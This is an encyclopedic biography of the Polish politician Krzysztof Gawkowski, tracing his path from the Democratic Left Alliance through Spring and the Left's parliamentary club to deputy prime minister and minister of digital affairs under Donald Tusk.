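# Krzysztof Gawkowski: from the Democratic Left Alliance to deputy prime minister of Poland

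## How did Gawkowski rise in the SLD, and why did he leave it?

Krzysztof Gawkowski (born in Warsaw on 11 April 1980) is a Polish left-wing politician. He has been deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs in Donald Tusk's government since 13 December 2023, and he still held both posts on 19 November 2026, when Rzeczpospolita published *Polsce grożą kary za niewdrożenie DSA* (2026), an interview with him about online safety law. He had earlier spent eighteen years in the Democratic Left Alliance (SLD), where he ran the party's head office, lost a leadership contest, and then served as deputy to the winner.

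### The Sejm and the parties of the left

The Sejm is the lower and more powerful house of the Polish parliament. Voters elect its 460 members from party lists in 41 constituencies, for terms of up to four years. Each voter marks one candidate, and the vote counts first for that candidate's list. The seats a list wins go to its candidates with the most votes. A party needs at least 5 per cent of the national vote to win any seats, and an alliance of parties needs 8 per cent. The higher threshold kept Gawkowski out of the Sejm in 2015.

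The SLD began in 1991 as an electoral alliance around the successor to Poland's communist party, and became a single party in April 1999. The political scientist Aleks Szczerbiak recounts that it governed from 1993 to 1997 and from 2001 to 2005. It won 41.04 per cent of the vote in the 2001 election, running with the small Labour Union, but fourteen years later it had no seats in parliament.

Halicka, in the Poznań doctoral thesis *Sojusz Lewicy Demokratycznej 1999–2015*, blames the SLD's fall on infighting, a string of corruption cases (many never cleared up), a drift away from social-democratic policy, and the fact that many voters still saw it as the old communist party under a new name. Halicka also points out that the right took over the left's welfare promises, with child benefits and higher minimum pensions. Part of this account rests on questionnaires Halicka sent to SLD deputies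 and senators, who had reasons to prefer some explanations to others. But Garsztecki (2013), in *Die polnische Linke zwischen Aufbruch und Dauerkrise*, had already named scandals, high unemployment and personal quarrels two years before the final defeat. The quarrels were bad enough that the party went through three chairmen between March 2004 and May 2005.

Razem, a left-wing party led by Adrian Zandberg, appeared in 2015 as a rival to the SLD. Robert Biedroń founded Spring (Wiosna) in 2019. Later that year the three parties formed an electoral alliance called The Left (Lewica), and in 2021 the SLD and Spring merged into New Left (Nowa Lewica), Gawkowski's present party. Their main opponent throughout was Law and Justice (PiS), the conservative party that governed from 2015 to 2023. Civic Platform, Tusk's centrist party, was the largest opposition party in those years, and the left split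 in 2018 over whether to join forces with it.

### Education and teaching

Gawkowski grew up in Wołomin, a town just outside Warsaw, and trained at a railway technical school. He worked at Jarmark Europa, a huge open-air market in a disused Warsaw stadium, and later ran an advertising company. He earned his degrees after entering politics, including a master's in political science from the Higher School of Communication and Social Media in Warsaw in 2006, about four years after he became a town councillor.

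From 2007 to 2008 he taught administrative law at the Higher School of Security and Protection, also in Warsaw. In 2011 the Aleksander Gieysztor Academy of Humanities in Pułtusk, a town north of the capital, awarded him a doctorate for a thesis comparing Polish local election law with the rest of Europe's. By then he had run in three local elections himself. His supervisor was Leszek Moczulski, an unexpected choice for a rising politician of the post-communist left, since Moczulski had founded the fiercely anti-communist Confederation of Independent Poland. Gawkowski then became an assistant professor at the Helena Chodkowska University of Technology and Commerce in Warsaw.

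Biographies disagree about what Gawkowski studied at the University of Warsaw. *Krzysztof Gawkowski*, the official biography on gov.pl, lists him as a graduate of postgraduate studies in labour law. According to unofficial accounts, he started a law degree there but dropped out. The postgraduate course is better documented, though the source is his own government's website. Both accounts could be true, because in Poland a postgraduate course of this kind is a short programme open to people with a degree in another field. Completing one does not make someone a lawyer, and he has no law degree in either account.

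### From Wołomin to the party's head office

As a teenager in the 1990s, Gawkowski belonged to the Federation of Young Social Democrats, a youth organisation of the post-communist left. He joined the SLD at 20, about a year before its landslide victory in 2001. He won a seat on the Wołomin town council in 2002 and again in 2006, according to *Krzysztof Gawkowski*, a speaker profile by the conference organiser Impact CEE. This fits the official biography, which dates his time on the council from 2002 to 2010. Another account puts him on the council "in 2002 and 2004", but this appears to be a mistake, since Poland held no general local elections in 2004.

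In 2010 he moved up to the Masovian Regional Assembly, the elected council of the region that includes Warsaw, and served there until 2014. He was building his career in local elected office while the party was shrinking nationally.

He first ran for the Sejm in 2011 and lost. He stood in constituency 16, which covers Płock and a broad belt of country towns west and north of Warsaw but not Wołomin, where he lived. *Gawkowski Krzysztof Kamil* (2011), the official return from the National Electoral Commission (PKW), gives him 5,503 votes, or 1.99 per cent of the valid votes in the constituency. He did well against his party colleagues, winning more than a quarter of the votes cast for the SLD list. His share of the list's vote was nearly 45 per cent in Mława county but under 9 per cent in Żuromin county. He lost because the list was weak, drawing only 20,798 votes across the whole constituency.

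Nationally the SLD finished with 8.2 per cent, behind a new anticlerical party led by the businessman Janusz Palikot. Leszek Miller, prime minister from 2001 to 2004, returned as party leader, and in 2012 Gawkowski became secretary general. In a Polish party, the chairman sets the political line and speaks for the party, while the secretary general runs the head office, the membership rolls, the regional branches and much of the practical work of a campaign. The post gave Gawkowski about as much influence as the party could offer a politician without a seat in the Sejm, and put him in regular contact with the local activists who would later vote for a leader. The liberal daily *Gazeta Wyborcza* titled a profile of him "Młody gensek SLD" ("The SLD's young *gensek*"), a joke at the party's expense, since *gensek* is slang for the general secretary of a communist party.

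### The defeat of 2015

In May 2015 the SLD's presidential candidate, the historian and television presenter Magdalena Ogórek, came fifth with only 2.38 per cent of the vote. The party looked for partners for the parliamentary election in October, and Gawkowski became one of the public faces of the search. In July a profile in *Polska Times* called him the "prince of Wołomin" and described his "fight for unity on the left".

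The result was the United Left, an alliance of the SLD, Palikot's party (by now renamed Your Movement), the Labour Union, the Polish Socialist Party and the Greens. Gawkowski stood for it in Bydgoszcz, a northern city about 250 kilometres from Wołomin. The alliance took 7.55 per cent of the vote. A single party needed only 5 per cent to enter the Sejm, but a registered alliance needed 8. Gawkowski and the alliance's other candidates therefore won no seats, regardless of their personal votes. Razem, which had declined to join, took another 3.6 per cent and also won no seats, leaving the Sejm without a left-wing party for the first time since 1989.

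The plan was sound in principle, since the scattered parties of the left risked falling short one by one. The obvious danger was that an alliance faced an electoral threshold three points higher, so the partners had to bring in at least that much between them to make it worthwhile. It is hard to establish how far Gawkowski was personally responsible for accepting the risk, but as secretary general he was near the centre of the campaign and could not easily claim later to have been an outsider.

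Within days of the vote, Gawkowski and other younger SLD politicians, including Dariusz Joński, Marek Balt and Tomasz Trela, called on Miller to retire from politics. Miller did not seek another term as leader, and in January 2016 ten people stood to replace him.

### Third place, and a deputy's job

The ten candidates set out their plans at a party convention in Warsaw and disagreed about almost everything. Zbyszek Zaborowski wanted the party to go back to its roots, while Joanna Senyszyn wanted it never again to promote "cucumber-like" figures, a pun on Ogórek's surname. Gawkowski went further than most and asked whether the SLD in its existing form had run its course. He thought the party should consider changing its name, though he had no new one to suggest. He also proposed drafting bills on the main social questions and then looking for allies to help pass them.

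Włodzimierz Czarzasty, a party veteran twenty years older than Gawkowski, planned instead to strengthen the local branches first, put the party's internal affairs in order, and only then build a coalition with other groups on the left. The activists who ran those branches were more comfortable with this message than with hearing that their party might be finished.

All members could vote in the first round, on 16 January, and almost 63 per cent of them did.

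| Candidate | First round (members) | Share | Second round (congress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Włodzimierz Czarzasty | 5,541 | 37.97% | 428 |
| Jerzy Wenderlich | 3,619 | 24.80% | 305 |
| Krzysztof Gawkowski | 3,294 | 22.57% | eliminated |

Gawkowski missed the run-off by 325 votes. This was a respectable result for a 35-year-old who had never sat in the Sejm and was running against Wenderlich, a former deputy speaker. More than a fifth of the voting members had backed a candidate willing to question the party's existence. A week later, delegates at the party congress chose Czarzasty. The SLD eventually gave up its name under his leadership. Halicka dates the formal change to New Left to 27 January 2020, by which time Gawkowski had left.

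After the contest, Gawkowski was a vice-chairman of the SLD, and Czarzasty was its only leader. Some English-language biographies say that Gawkowski became "co-leader" in 2016, which is wrong or at best a loose translation. XYZ's *Mr. Czarzasty wins party elections in New Left*, a Polish news site's report on the party congress of December 2025, says he spent two years as vice-chairman under Czarzasty before joining Biedroń. The news portal Interia also called him the SLD's former deputy head when he changed parties in 2018. However, the period from January 2016 to November 2018 is closer to three years than two.

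The post of vice-chairman carried little power outside the party. The SLD had no members of parliament, and the next parliamentary election was almost four years away. Czarzasty recalled at the same 2025 congress that the party had stood at 2 per cent in the polls when he took over.

### The break of November 2018

The SLD did not gain from Poland's local elections in autumn 2018. In an interview summarised by the political news site 300Polityka (2018), Miller, the party's former leader, said that PiS had gained two million votes since 2014 and the coalition around Civic Platform one million, while the SLD had lost 30,000. He called the result of the SLD's candidate for mayor of Warsaw a disgrace.

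Gawkowski resigned from the party on 6 November, two days after the run-offs and four days after the publication of his book on technology, *Cyberkolonializm*. In his Facebook announcement, quoted by 300Polityka (2018), he called the decision "very difficult" and said that his "over eighteen years" in the SLD had left him with good memories and that the people he had met there would go on inspiring him. The quoted lines contain no reason for leaving and no complaint about Czarzasty or the party's direction.

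His motives therefore have to be inferred from the circumstances, which suggest fairly clearly that he saw better prospects in a new party. By 16 November, ten days after resigning, he had joined the left-wing movement that Biedroń was building from scratch. (Some accounts date their cooperation to 2019, when the movement became a formal party, but Interia reported it that November.) He had told the SLD in 2016 that its formula might be exhausted, and it had since gone through another set of elections without growing. This doesn't prove that he left over strategy. He was 38 and had twice failed to enter the Sejm, so ambition also gave him an obvious reason to look for a more promising party.

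Gawkowski had wanted Miller out of politics three years earlier, but Miller praised him the next day. He called the departure "a problem for the SLD" because Gawkowski was very capable and had a future. Miller was less sure about Biedroń's new movement. Biedroń seemed to avoid the word "left-wing" and say "progressive" instead, and Miller thought everyone would be moving in a fog until the movement published a programme.

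There is no documented reply from Czarzasty that names Gawkowski. The closest is an announcement he made as chairman on 15 December, after a meeting of the SLD's national council. 300Polityka's *Czarzasty* (2018) reports him saying that no member had the right to stand on another party's list, and that from then on no member would say anything negative about the SLD in the media. The announcement was at least as much a preparation for the European elections of May 2019 as a response to Gawkowski, who had left five weeks earlier while vice-chairman. The same meeting authorised the leadership to negotiate a coalition for those elections, which gave the party good reason to stop members from making separate deals.

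Other well-known members left too. In *Kazimierz Chrzanowski*, a Radio Kraków interview from the summer of 2019, Bańka asked Chrzanowski, a former regional head of the SLD, what was happening on the left. He replied that something was not right if vice-chairmen Gawkowski and Wenderlich and the former deputy Katarzyna Piekarska were all leaving Czarzasty. He thought the party had closed in on itself and its leadership did not value experienced people. Chrzanowski was hardly neutral, as he was a candidate on Civic Coalition's list at the time and was in dispute with the SLD over whether he was still a member. But Wenderlich and Gawkowski, who had finished directly behind Czarzasty in 2016, had both left within four years, Wenderlich moving towards the centre and Gawkowski to a new party of the left.

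### Biedroń's new party

Biedroń had a higher public profile than anyone in the SLD. He had been a member of parliament and a founder of Poland's LGBT movement, and had just stepped down as mayor of Słupsk, a town near the Baltic coast. Foreign newspapers often called him the Polish Macron, a comparison that *If Biedroń is to help rebuild the Polish left* (Social Europe, 2018) urged him to shed. When Gawkowski joined Biedroń's political movement, it did not yet have a name or a published programme.

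Biedroń launched the movement as a party on 3 February 2019, at a convention in Warsaw's Torwar arena (300Polityka 2019). He named it Spring and promised abortion on demand up to the twelfth week, civil partnerships and same-sex marriage, the closure of all coal mines by 2035, a minimum wage at 60 per cent of the average, and an end to religion classes in schools. The programme was left-wing, whatever Biedroń called it, and its policies on the church and coal were radical by Polish standards. It settled Miller's doubt about where the movement stood.

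The other doubt was harder to answer. Critics accused Biedroń of splitting the opposition and so helping the government. He told the convention that neither Civic Platform nor PiS had solved the country's problems and that both lived off their conflict with each other. The SLD was then discussing a joint list with Civic Platform, reasoning that only a broad front could beat PiS. Shortly before the launch, Szczerbiak wrote that the new party had a good chance of early success but much poorer odds of lasting.

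## What did he do as leader of the Left in the Sejm?

### Three lists in May, one in October

Gawkowski became secretary general of Spring, the same job he had held in the SLD, and ran for the European Parliament on its list in May 2019. Spring won about 6 per cent of the vote and three seats, but he was not elected. He did not run in Bydgoszcz, where he stood for the Sejm in 2015 and 2019. Krajowe Biuro Wyborcze's *Obwieszczenie o listach kandydatów PE 2019* (2019), the official notice of candidates there, lists Wanda Nowicka, a former deputy speaker of the Sejm, first among Spring's ten candidates.

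Left-wing voters in Bydgoszcz could choose from three lists that May. One was Spring's. Another belonged to the European Coalition, a broad alliance around Civic Platform, which put its own Radosław Sikorski first and the SLD's Janusz Zemke second. Razem and two small allies ran the third, headed by Paulina Matysiak, and won little more than 1 per cent of the national vote.

The European Coalition lost to PiS and broke up over the summer. Civic Platform decided to run in the October parliamentary election without the SLD, and on 19 July the SLD, Spring and Razem announced that they would run together. None of them had another good option. The SLD had lost its larger partner, and Razem had run alone in 2015 and won no seats. Spring had launched five months earlier as an alternative to both PiS and Civic Platform, so it could hardly join Civic Platform.

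The three parties registered their list under the SLD's name alone. This exempted them from the 8 per cent threshold for alliances, which had kept the United Left out of parliament in 2015. Gawkowski therefore stood on a list named after the party he had left eleven months earlier.

The precaution proved unnecessary. The official results, Państwowa Komisja Wyborcza's *Zbiorcze wyniki głosowania w wyborach do Sejmu Rzeczypospolitej Polskiej* (2019), give the list 2,319,946 votes, or 12.56 per cent, and 49 seats. It came third, behind PiS with 235 seats and Civic Coalition, the alliance led by Civic Platform, with 134. In 2015 the United Left and Razem had taken about 11 per cent between them and won no seats. The left's vote share had therefore risen by little more than a percentage point in four years, and it returned to parliament mainly because its parties had stopped competing with each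 other.

The list won two of the twelve seats in Bydgoszcz, one for Gawkowski and one for Jan Szopiński. Gawkowski entered the Sejm at 39, on his third attempt. Two former SLD politicians, Dariusz Joński and Katarzyna Piekarska, won seats for Civic Coalition the same day. Joński had joined Gawkowski in calling for Miller's retirement in 2015.

### Chairing a club of three parties

Gawkowski became chair of the Left's parliamentary club when the new Sejm first met, on 12 November 2019. A club needs at least fifteen deputies, while a smaller group, called a circle, needs three. A club chair speaks for the members in major debates, discusses the Sejm's timetable with the speaker and the other clubs, and has to get members to turn up and vote as agreed. The chair has few ways to force them, because a deputy whom the club punishes or expels keeps the seat and can take it to another party.

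By the usual count, the SLD had 24 of the club's 49 deputies, Spring 19 and Razem six. The club also had two senators, Gabriela Morawska-Stanecka of Spring and Wojciech Konieczny, who led the Polish Socialist Party, a fourth and much smaller ally. The SLD was the largest party in the club but had just under half of its members, although some biographies say it had a majority.

Gawkowski was probably chosen as part of a division of posts. Czarzasty, the SLD's leader, became a deputy speaker of the Sejm. Biedroń had won a seat in the European Parliament in May and kept it, so he could not lead the club. Spring had nearly two-fifths of the club's deputies and a fair claim to the other senior post, and Gawkowski was its chief organiser. He had also run the SLD's head office for four years, so he already knew many of the people he would have to manage.

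The arrangement also limited what Gawkowski could do, and his work was closer to a chief whip's than to a party leader's. The Left's deputies answered to three party leaderships, and Czarzasty, Biedroń and Zandberg settled the largest questions among themselves.

Biedroń ran for president in June 2020 and came sixth with 432,129 votes, or 2.22 per cent, less than a fifth of what the joint list had received eight months before. In October the Constitutional Tribunal banned almost all abortions, and the Left supported the mass protests that followed. The Left's parliamentary club then began to lose members. Hanna Gill-Piątek left in late 2020 for Poland 2050, the new centrist party of the television presenter Szymon Hołownia. Monika Pawłowska left in March 2021 for Agreement (Porozumienie), a junior partner in the PiS government. Both had entered the Sejm through Spring.

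### The recovery fund vote

The decision that caused the most trouble was how to vote that spring on an agreement between EU governments to borrow €750 billion together to repair the damage of the pandemic. Poland stood to receive about €57 billion in grants and loans. All the member states had to ratify the agreement, so a defeat in the Sejm could have delayed the money for the whole EU.

United Poland, a eurosceptic party whose deputies had entered the Sejm on the PiS list, refused to support ratification. Its leader, the justice minister Zbigniew Ziobro, said ratification would mean accepting the "diktat of Brussels and Berlin". The PiS list had won only four seats more than a majority in 2019, so PiS needed opposition votes.

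On 26 April 2021 the leaders of the Left's three parties offered it, on six conditions. As Notes from Poland's *Polish left offers conditional support for conservative government* (2021) reported, they wanted:

- at least 30 per cent of the money for local government
- 75,000 cheap flats for rent
- €1 billion for county hospitals
- €400 million for firms in hard-hit trades such as hotels and restaurants
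- a committee to monitor the spending
- a detailed plan for the part of the money that Poland would borrow

The government's spokesman called this a "constructive" position, and the two sides arranged to meet the next morning. The Left got most of what it had asked for. According to Radio Kraków's *Lewica*, the government accepted the flats and the share for local government, and promised the hospitals €850 million, €150 million less than the Left had originally demanded.

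The monitoring committee is harder to judge, because the Left's own deputies described it differently. Defending the talks before the vote, Daria Gosek-Popiołek said in Radio Kraków's *Poseł Gdula* that the committee would bring together trade unions, employers, local authorities and the government. After the vote, her colleague Maciej Gdula told Radio Kraków that its members would represent local authorities and trade unions, but not the government. The difference mattered because the main argument against the deal was that nobody could stop PiS from spending the money as it liked.

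Civic Coalition made that argument, even though it was strongly pro-European. It also believed that the opposition parties could bring down the government and force early elections if they all refused to help it. Katarzyna Lubnauer, a deputy from Modern, a liberal party within Civic Coalition, accused the Left of "throwing a lifebelt to a drowning person". She said that the only conditions worth setting were the end of the government and new elections.

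Some of the Left's own supporters were uneasy too. FSSM (2021), a federation of associations of former soldiers and officers, wrote that the agreement with PiS had made its members doubt how well the Left's leaders understood the political situation. The SLD needed these people's support. PiS had cut the pensions of many who had served the communist state, and anger over the cuts had brought older voters back to the left. The federation addressed its letter to Czarzasty, Biedroń and Zandberg, not Gawkowski, presumably because it held the three party leaders responsible for the deal.

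Czarzasty's defence was that every party should do what it could to bring the money to Poland and see that it was spent sensibly and under public supervision. Gdula argued that the Left could not turn its back on the EU, and that European supervision and the new committee left little room for abuse. The Left had also made its votes conditional on the government formally sending the final spending plan to the European Commission. The government did so on 3 May.

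The Sejm voted the following evening. Notes from Poland's *Polish parliament approves EU Covid fund amid splits in ruling coalition* (2021) reports 290 votes in favour, 33 against and 133 abstentions. The Left voted for ratification as promised, as did most deputies from Poland 2050 and the Polish People's Party (PSL), an agrarian party. Those against included United Poland, the far-right Confederation and three PiS rebels. Most Civic Coalition deputies abstained, but Franciszek Sterczewski voted in favour. He accepted that PiS would boast about the investments but did not think that was a reason to refuse money that would improve people's lives.

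The bill would have passed without the support of the Left's 47 deputies, although Emerging Europe's *Why is the left propping up Poland's right-wing government?* credits them with getting it through. If all 47 and everyone who abstained had voted against it, it would still have passed by 243 votes to 213, thanks to the two centrist parties. The Left did, however, end the hope of a united opposition more than a week before the vote, and a united opposition could have won.

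The European Commission held back Poland's money because of what PiS had done to the courts, and the first payment arrived only in December 2023, after Tusk had taken office. PiS therefore had no chance to misspend the funds, and the Left could not show that its conditions worked. Still, the Left had the better case on the vote itself, because the money Tusk's government later received depended on ratification, and a defeat was never certain to produce an early election. But the vote did political damage. Notes from Poland judged that Civic Coalition's hopes of a broad opposition alliance were "in tatters", and many in the SLD were angry that their leader had dealt with PiS at all.

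### The merger and the people who left

Czarzasty and Biedroń had announced soon after the 2019 election that they would merge their parties. They planned to keep the SLD's organisation under a new name, so the SLD legally became New Left early in 2020, before Spring joined it. The pandemic delayed the rest of the merger. Spring's members voted on 11 June 2021 to dissolve their party, and a congress in Warsaw completed the merger on 9 October.

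By then many SLD branches were in revolt over Czarzasty's cooperation with PiS and the terms he had given Spring. Opponents said the SLD had 24,000 members and Spring only about 500, yet the two parties were to have equal status, each with its own faction and co-chairman. The figure for Spring looks too low, or was out of date by October, when 936 delegates from its faction voted at the congress. Miller and the former president Aleksander Kwaśniewski also criticised Czarzasty's leadership.

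Over the summer Czarzasty suspended four of the rebels from the party: Tomasz Trela, Andrzej Rozenek, Bogusław Wontor and Joanna Senyszyn. All four were Sejm deputies elected on the joint list. The episode shows how little control Gawkowski had over discipline in the Left, even though he chaired its club. The quarrel was about who would control the SLD, which Gawkowski had left, and Czarzasty, as its chairman, could punish deputies whose votes Gawkowski still needed.

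At the congress, Czarzasty won the vote in the SLD faction by 887 to 152 against Piotr Rączkowski, a little-known member who ran in protest at the way the party was being created. Security staff removed Rączkowski from the hall on the grounds that he was not a delegate. Biedroń ran unopposed in the Spring faction.

*Zjednoczeni* ("United"), an account of the congress, describes how Czarzasty bargained with his other critics. Marek Balt expected to become a vice-chairman, found he was not on the list of candidates, and walked out with about 20 delegates. Trela accepted a vice-chair's post for Małgorzata Moskwa-Wodnicka and a promise that he would take over as head of the SLD faction, though nobody had defined the powers of that job. Both men had stood beside Gawkowski in 2015 when the younger SLD politicians told Miller to step down.

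Gawkowski came out of the congress better than either of them. He became one of the new party's 14 vice-chairmen and, as XYZ notes, represented the Spring faction. He had avoided the SLD's infighting by leaving before it started. After eighteen years in the SLD and less than three in Spring, he was again a vice-chairman in a party led by Czarzasty, but this time he owed the post to Biedroń's side.

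Two months later, on 14 December 2021, the losing side broke away. The deputies Rozenek, Senyszyn and Robert Kwiatkowski left the club, along with both its senators, Morawska-Stanecka and Konieczny, and formed a group under the name of Konieczny's Polish Socialist Party. The following March the rebels founded an association whose Polish initials were also SLD. They accused Czarzasty of tyranny and an "unfair division of power". They also thought a left-wing party should talk less about abortion and LGBT rights and more about jobs and public services. Miller later joined them, as did Zbyszek Zaborowski, one of Gawkowski's rivals for the SLD leadership in 2016.

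In two years Gawkowski's club had lost five of its original 49 deputies and both senators. He deserves little of the blame, since Gill-Piątek and Pawłowska had gone in opposite political directions and the December group complained mostly about Czarzasty and the merger. But keeping members together was a large part of his job as chair.

In February 2023 the Polish Socialist Party withdrew its name from the rebels' group and decided to run with New Left in that autumn's election. Rozenek stood for Civic Coalition instead and lost his seat. Razem, which had never joined New Left, remained in the club throughout Gawkowski's time as chair. He handed the post to Anna Maria Żukowska on 12 December 2023, the day before he became a minister.

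### Committee work on digital affairs

Little in Gawkowski's parliamentary record pointed towards the ministry he received. His official biography on gov.pl lists him as a member of the Sejm committee on digitisation, innovation and modern technologies. It gives no dates, but he probably sat on the committee in the 2019–2023 term. *Komisje w Sejmie IX Kadencji* (2023), a list compiled by the Polish fact-checking organisation Demagog, names Jan Grabiec of Civic Coalition as the committee's first chairman in that term. Wiesław Szczepański of the Left chaired the administration and internal affairs committee.

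As the next Sejm was filling its committees, a Sejm (2023) motion of 20 November proposed Gawkowski for the same administration and internal affairs committee. The position suited his doctorate in local election law and twelve years in local government. His 2018 book *Cyberkolonializm* shows an interest in technology more clearly than any of his known committee work.

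## How did he become deputy prime minister, and how strong is his position?

### A smaller Left that Tusk needed

The Left entered government after losing almost half its seats. In the parliamentary election of 15 October 2023 it won 1,859,018 votes, or 8.61 per cent, and went from 49 deputies to 26. Gawkowski kept his seat in Bydgoszcz with 21,831 votes. The Left again registered its list under a single party's name, this time New Left's, though its vote share would also have narrowly cleared the threshold for alliances.

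PiS came first with 194 seats, 37 short of a majority, and every other group refused to work with it. Civic Coalition had 157 seats, and Third Way, an alliance of PSL and Hołownia's Poland 2050, had 65. Together they were nine short of the 231 needed for a majority, and the Left's 26 brought the total to 248.

Seven of those 26 deputies belonged to Razem, which decided not to join the government. Its leaders said that the other parties had refused to guarantee its demands, including the decriminalisation of abortion and fixed levels of spending on health, science and housing. Razem still promised to vote for Tusk's cabinet, but he needed only New Left's 19 deputies, not Razem's seven, to complete his majority. However, New Left had no other government to join, so a threat to leave would not have been very convincing.

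### How the partners divided the offices

President Andrzej Duda, a former PiS politician, gave PiS the first chance to form a government. The opposition parties still signed their own agreement on 10 November, a month before they could take power. Under the agreement, Tusk would be prime minister, with Gawkowski and the PSL leader Władysław Kosiniak-Kamysz as his deputies, according to Notes from Poland's *Polish opposition groups sign agreement setting out programme for future coalition government* (2023). Civic Coalition would also provide the speaker of the Senate. Hołownia would be speaker of the Sejm for the first half of the four-year term and Czarzasty for the second.

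While he was still chair of the Left's club, Gawkowski defended the rotating speakership in an interview with the television channel TVN24. According to TVP Parlament's summary, he argued that there should be two speakers because two groups were working with Civic Platform, which would have the prime minister. This was a good argument for the Left because it was based on the number of groups, regardless of their size. Third Way had two and a half times as many deputies as the Left, but each got one deputy prime minister and half a term as speaker. Third Way did get more ministries.

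Gawkowski became the Left's highest-ranking minister largely because the party's two leaders had other jobs. The Sejm (2023) made Czarzasty a deputy speaker by resolution on 13 November, and he was due to become speaker two years later. The speaker has great influence over which bills the Sejm debates and acts as president if the office falls vacant, so Czarzasty had good reason to wait. Biedroń was still a member of the European Parliament. Gawkowski had led the Left's parliamentary club for four years and was the obvious next choice, though there is no public record of how the party chose him.

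Gawkowski had less standing than the other deputy prime minister, Kosiniak-Kamysz, who led his own party. Gawkowski was only a vice-chairman of New Left.

### Why digital affairs?

There is no documented explanation of why the Left received the digital ministry. The coalition agreement promised Gawkowski the title of deputy prime minister but no particular department. According to Brussels Signal's *New Polish parliamentary majority signs detail-lite coalition agreement* (2023), the agreement gave no details of the government's other posts.

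The digital portfolio looks more like one chosen to suit Gawkowski than one his party particularly wanted, though this is a guess from the outcome. The best evidence is his background. His official biography on gov.pl calls him an expert in national cybersecurity, which fits his 2018 book on technology. His party's other ministries were family and labour, science, and equality. Family and labour was the one a left-wing party would naturally want most, and it went to Agnieszka Dziemianowicz-Bąk.

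### The appointment

Duda appointed a PiS government under Mateusz Morawiecki on 27 November, although it had no majority. The Sejm voted it down on 11 December and elected Tusk prime minister the same day, by 248 votes to 201.

Tusk presented his programme and ministers on 12 December, and the Sejm approved them, again by 248 votes to 201. The Sejm (2023) resolution elected Gawkowski deputy prime minister and minister of digital affairs. Duda swore the government in the next day, and Instytut Pamięci Narodowej's *Dane osoby pełniącej funkcje publiczne* (2024), an official register of people in public office, dates both of Gawkowski's posts from then.

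The Sejm chose the cabinet that included Gawkowski under article 154(3) of the constitution, which applies when the president's first choice fails. The president then has to appoint the prime minister and ministers the Sejm has chosen, so Duda could delay Gawkowski's appointment but could not refuse it. Usually, the president appoints a government first, and it then asks the Sejm for its confidence.

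### What a deputy prime minister can do

The title of deputy prime minister carries little power of its own, so Gawkowski's legal powers come almost entirely from his ministry. The constitution allows a government to have deputy prime ministers but does not require any or limit their number. One of them can chair cabinet meetings when the prime minister is away, and the prime minister can give them extra tasks. They cannot give orders to other ministers. They also do not automatically become prime minister if the prime minister resigns, because the whole government resigns too.

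The title is still politically useful because it marks him as the Left's senior representative in the cabinet and ranks him above most other ministers, even though his department is small.

He has no legal protection against dismissal. Under article 161 of the constitution, the president changes the cabinet at the prime minister's request, so Tusk can ask for Gawkowski's removal at any time without a vote in the Sejm. Whether Tusk could do so without endangering his government depends on the Left's votes.

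### A young ministry and a wider brief

The Ministry of Digital Affairs has had an unsettled history. The PiS government created it in December 2015 by splitting up the old Ministry of Administration and Digitisation. Its first minister, Anna Streżyńska, lost the job in January 2018. Morawiecki, then prime minister, supervised the ministry for three months until Marek Zagórski took over.

The government abolished the ministry in October 2020 and moved its work into the prime minister's office. It restored the ministry on 1 May 2023 under Janusz Cieszyński, so the department Gawkowski took over in December was seven months old in its current form. Both changes required only cabinet regulations, so a future government could close the ministry again without passing a law, which would be much harder to imagine with defence or finance.

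Gawkowski is also the government's plenipotentiary for cybersecurity, a post created by a 2018 law to coordinate policy across departments. Poland has three national teams that respond to cyberattacks. One works at NASK, a research institute under the digital ministry, and the other two belong to the army and the Internal Security Agency. As minister, Gawkowski has authority over only the NASK team, but as plenipotentiary he coordinates policy that affects all three, although the soldiers and intelligence officers still answer to their own superiors. For his cybersecurity work, being plenipotentiary probably matters more than being deputy prime minister.

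### A loyal partner in the coalition

Gawkowski has defended the coalition even when his party disagreed with it. In Radio Kielce's *Krzysztof Gawkowski ocenia rok pracy rządu na mocną czwórkę z plusem*, an interview, he gave the government's first year the equivalent of a strong B-plus and said the coalition would last the full term. The Left opposed Tusk's plan to suspend the right to claim asylum at the time. Gawkowski said he opposed the suspension too but wanted a compromise, and he argued that the Left objected to only three words in the 36-page migration strategy.

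In late 2024 some people suggested Gawkowski as the Left's candidate for president. The interviewer in Radio Kraków's *Daria Gosek-Popiołek* recalled him saying on television that he would run if the party told him to, but did not want to. In Radio Kraków's *Wicepremier Krzysztof Gawkowski*, he named Magdalena Biejat and Dziemianowicz-Bąk as the frontrunners. The party chose Biejat, a deputy speaker of the Senate who had left Razem that autumn.

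He was probably wise to stay out of the presidential race. In the first round, in May 2025, Biejat finished behind her former party colleague Zandberg. Razem had moved into opposition by then, and its departure had reduced the Left's club to 21 deputies. Rafał Trzaskowski, the candidate of Tusk's party, lost the run-off to Karol Nawrocki, whom PiS supported. Tusk then called a confidence vote and won it on 11 June by 243 to 210, with all five Razem deputies voting against him.

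Tusk then reshuffled the government on 24 July 2025. Gawkowski kept both his posts, but the Left's minister for equality, Katarzyna Kotula, lost her place in the cabinet. Marcin Kulasek had already replaced the party's science minister, Dariusz Wieczorek, in January. Of the Left's four original ministers, only Gawkowski and Dziemianowicz-Bąk remained in the cabinet.

### Nominating Czarzasty

Hołownia resigned as speaker in November 2025, as the coalition agreement required, and Gawkowski presented Czarzasty's candidacy to the Sejm on 18 November. According to Polskie Radio's *Polish parliament elects left-wing MP as new Speaker* (2025), most PiS deputies walked out during Gawkowski's speech, chanting "down with communism", because Czarzasty had belonged to the party that ruled Poland before 1989. Gawkowski answered that Czarzasty had "taken ownership of his past". He also praised Czarzasty's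 "iron consistency", sense of humour and skill at calming the chamber as deputy speaker.

Czarzasty won by 236 votes to 209, twelve more than he needed. Razem did not support him.

Gawkowski was now asking the Sejm to elect his old rival Czarzasty as speaker, one of the highest offices in the state. New Left was due to elect a leader in less than a month, and Gawkowski was expected to challenge Czarzasty for the leadership. The coalition had promised Czarzasty the speakership two years earlier, so the speech did little to decide the vote.

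### The leadership contest of December 2025

New Left decided in May 2025 to abolish its SLD and Spring factions and to replace its two co-chairmen with a single leader. The change took effect at the party congress on 14 December and ended the factional arrangement that had given Gawkowski his place in the leadership.

Accounts differ on whether he formally entered the race. Some list him with Dziemianowicz-Bąk and the Łódź deputy Tomasz Trela as having announced their candidacies. Dziemianowicz-Bąk announced hers on 1 May, but there is no such date for Gawkowski. XYZ is inconsistent, reporting that he "had signaled" a challenge but also that all three had declared months earlier. He probably let it be known that he wanted the job without launching a formal campaign. Commentators treated him and Dziemianowicz-Bąk as the strongest alternatives to Czarzasty, with Gawkowski the more conciliatory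 towards Tusk.

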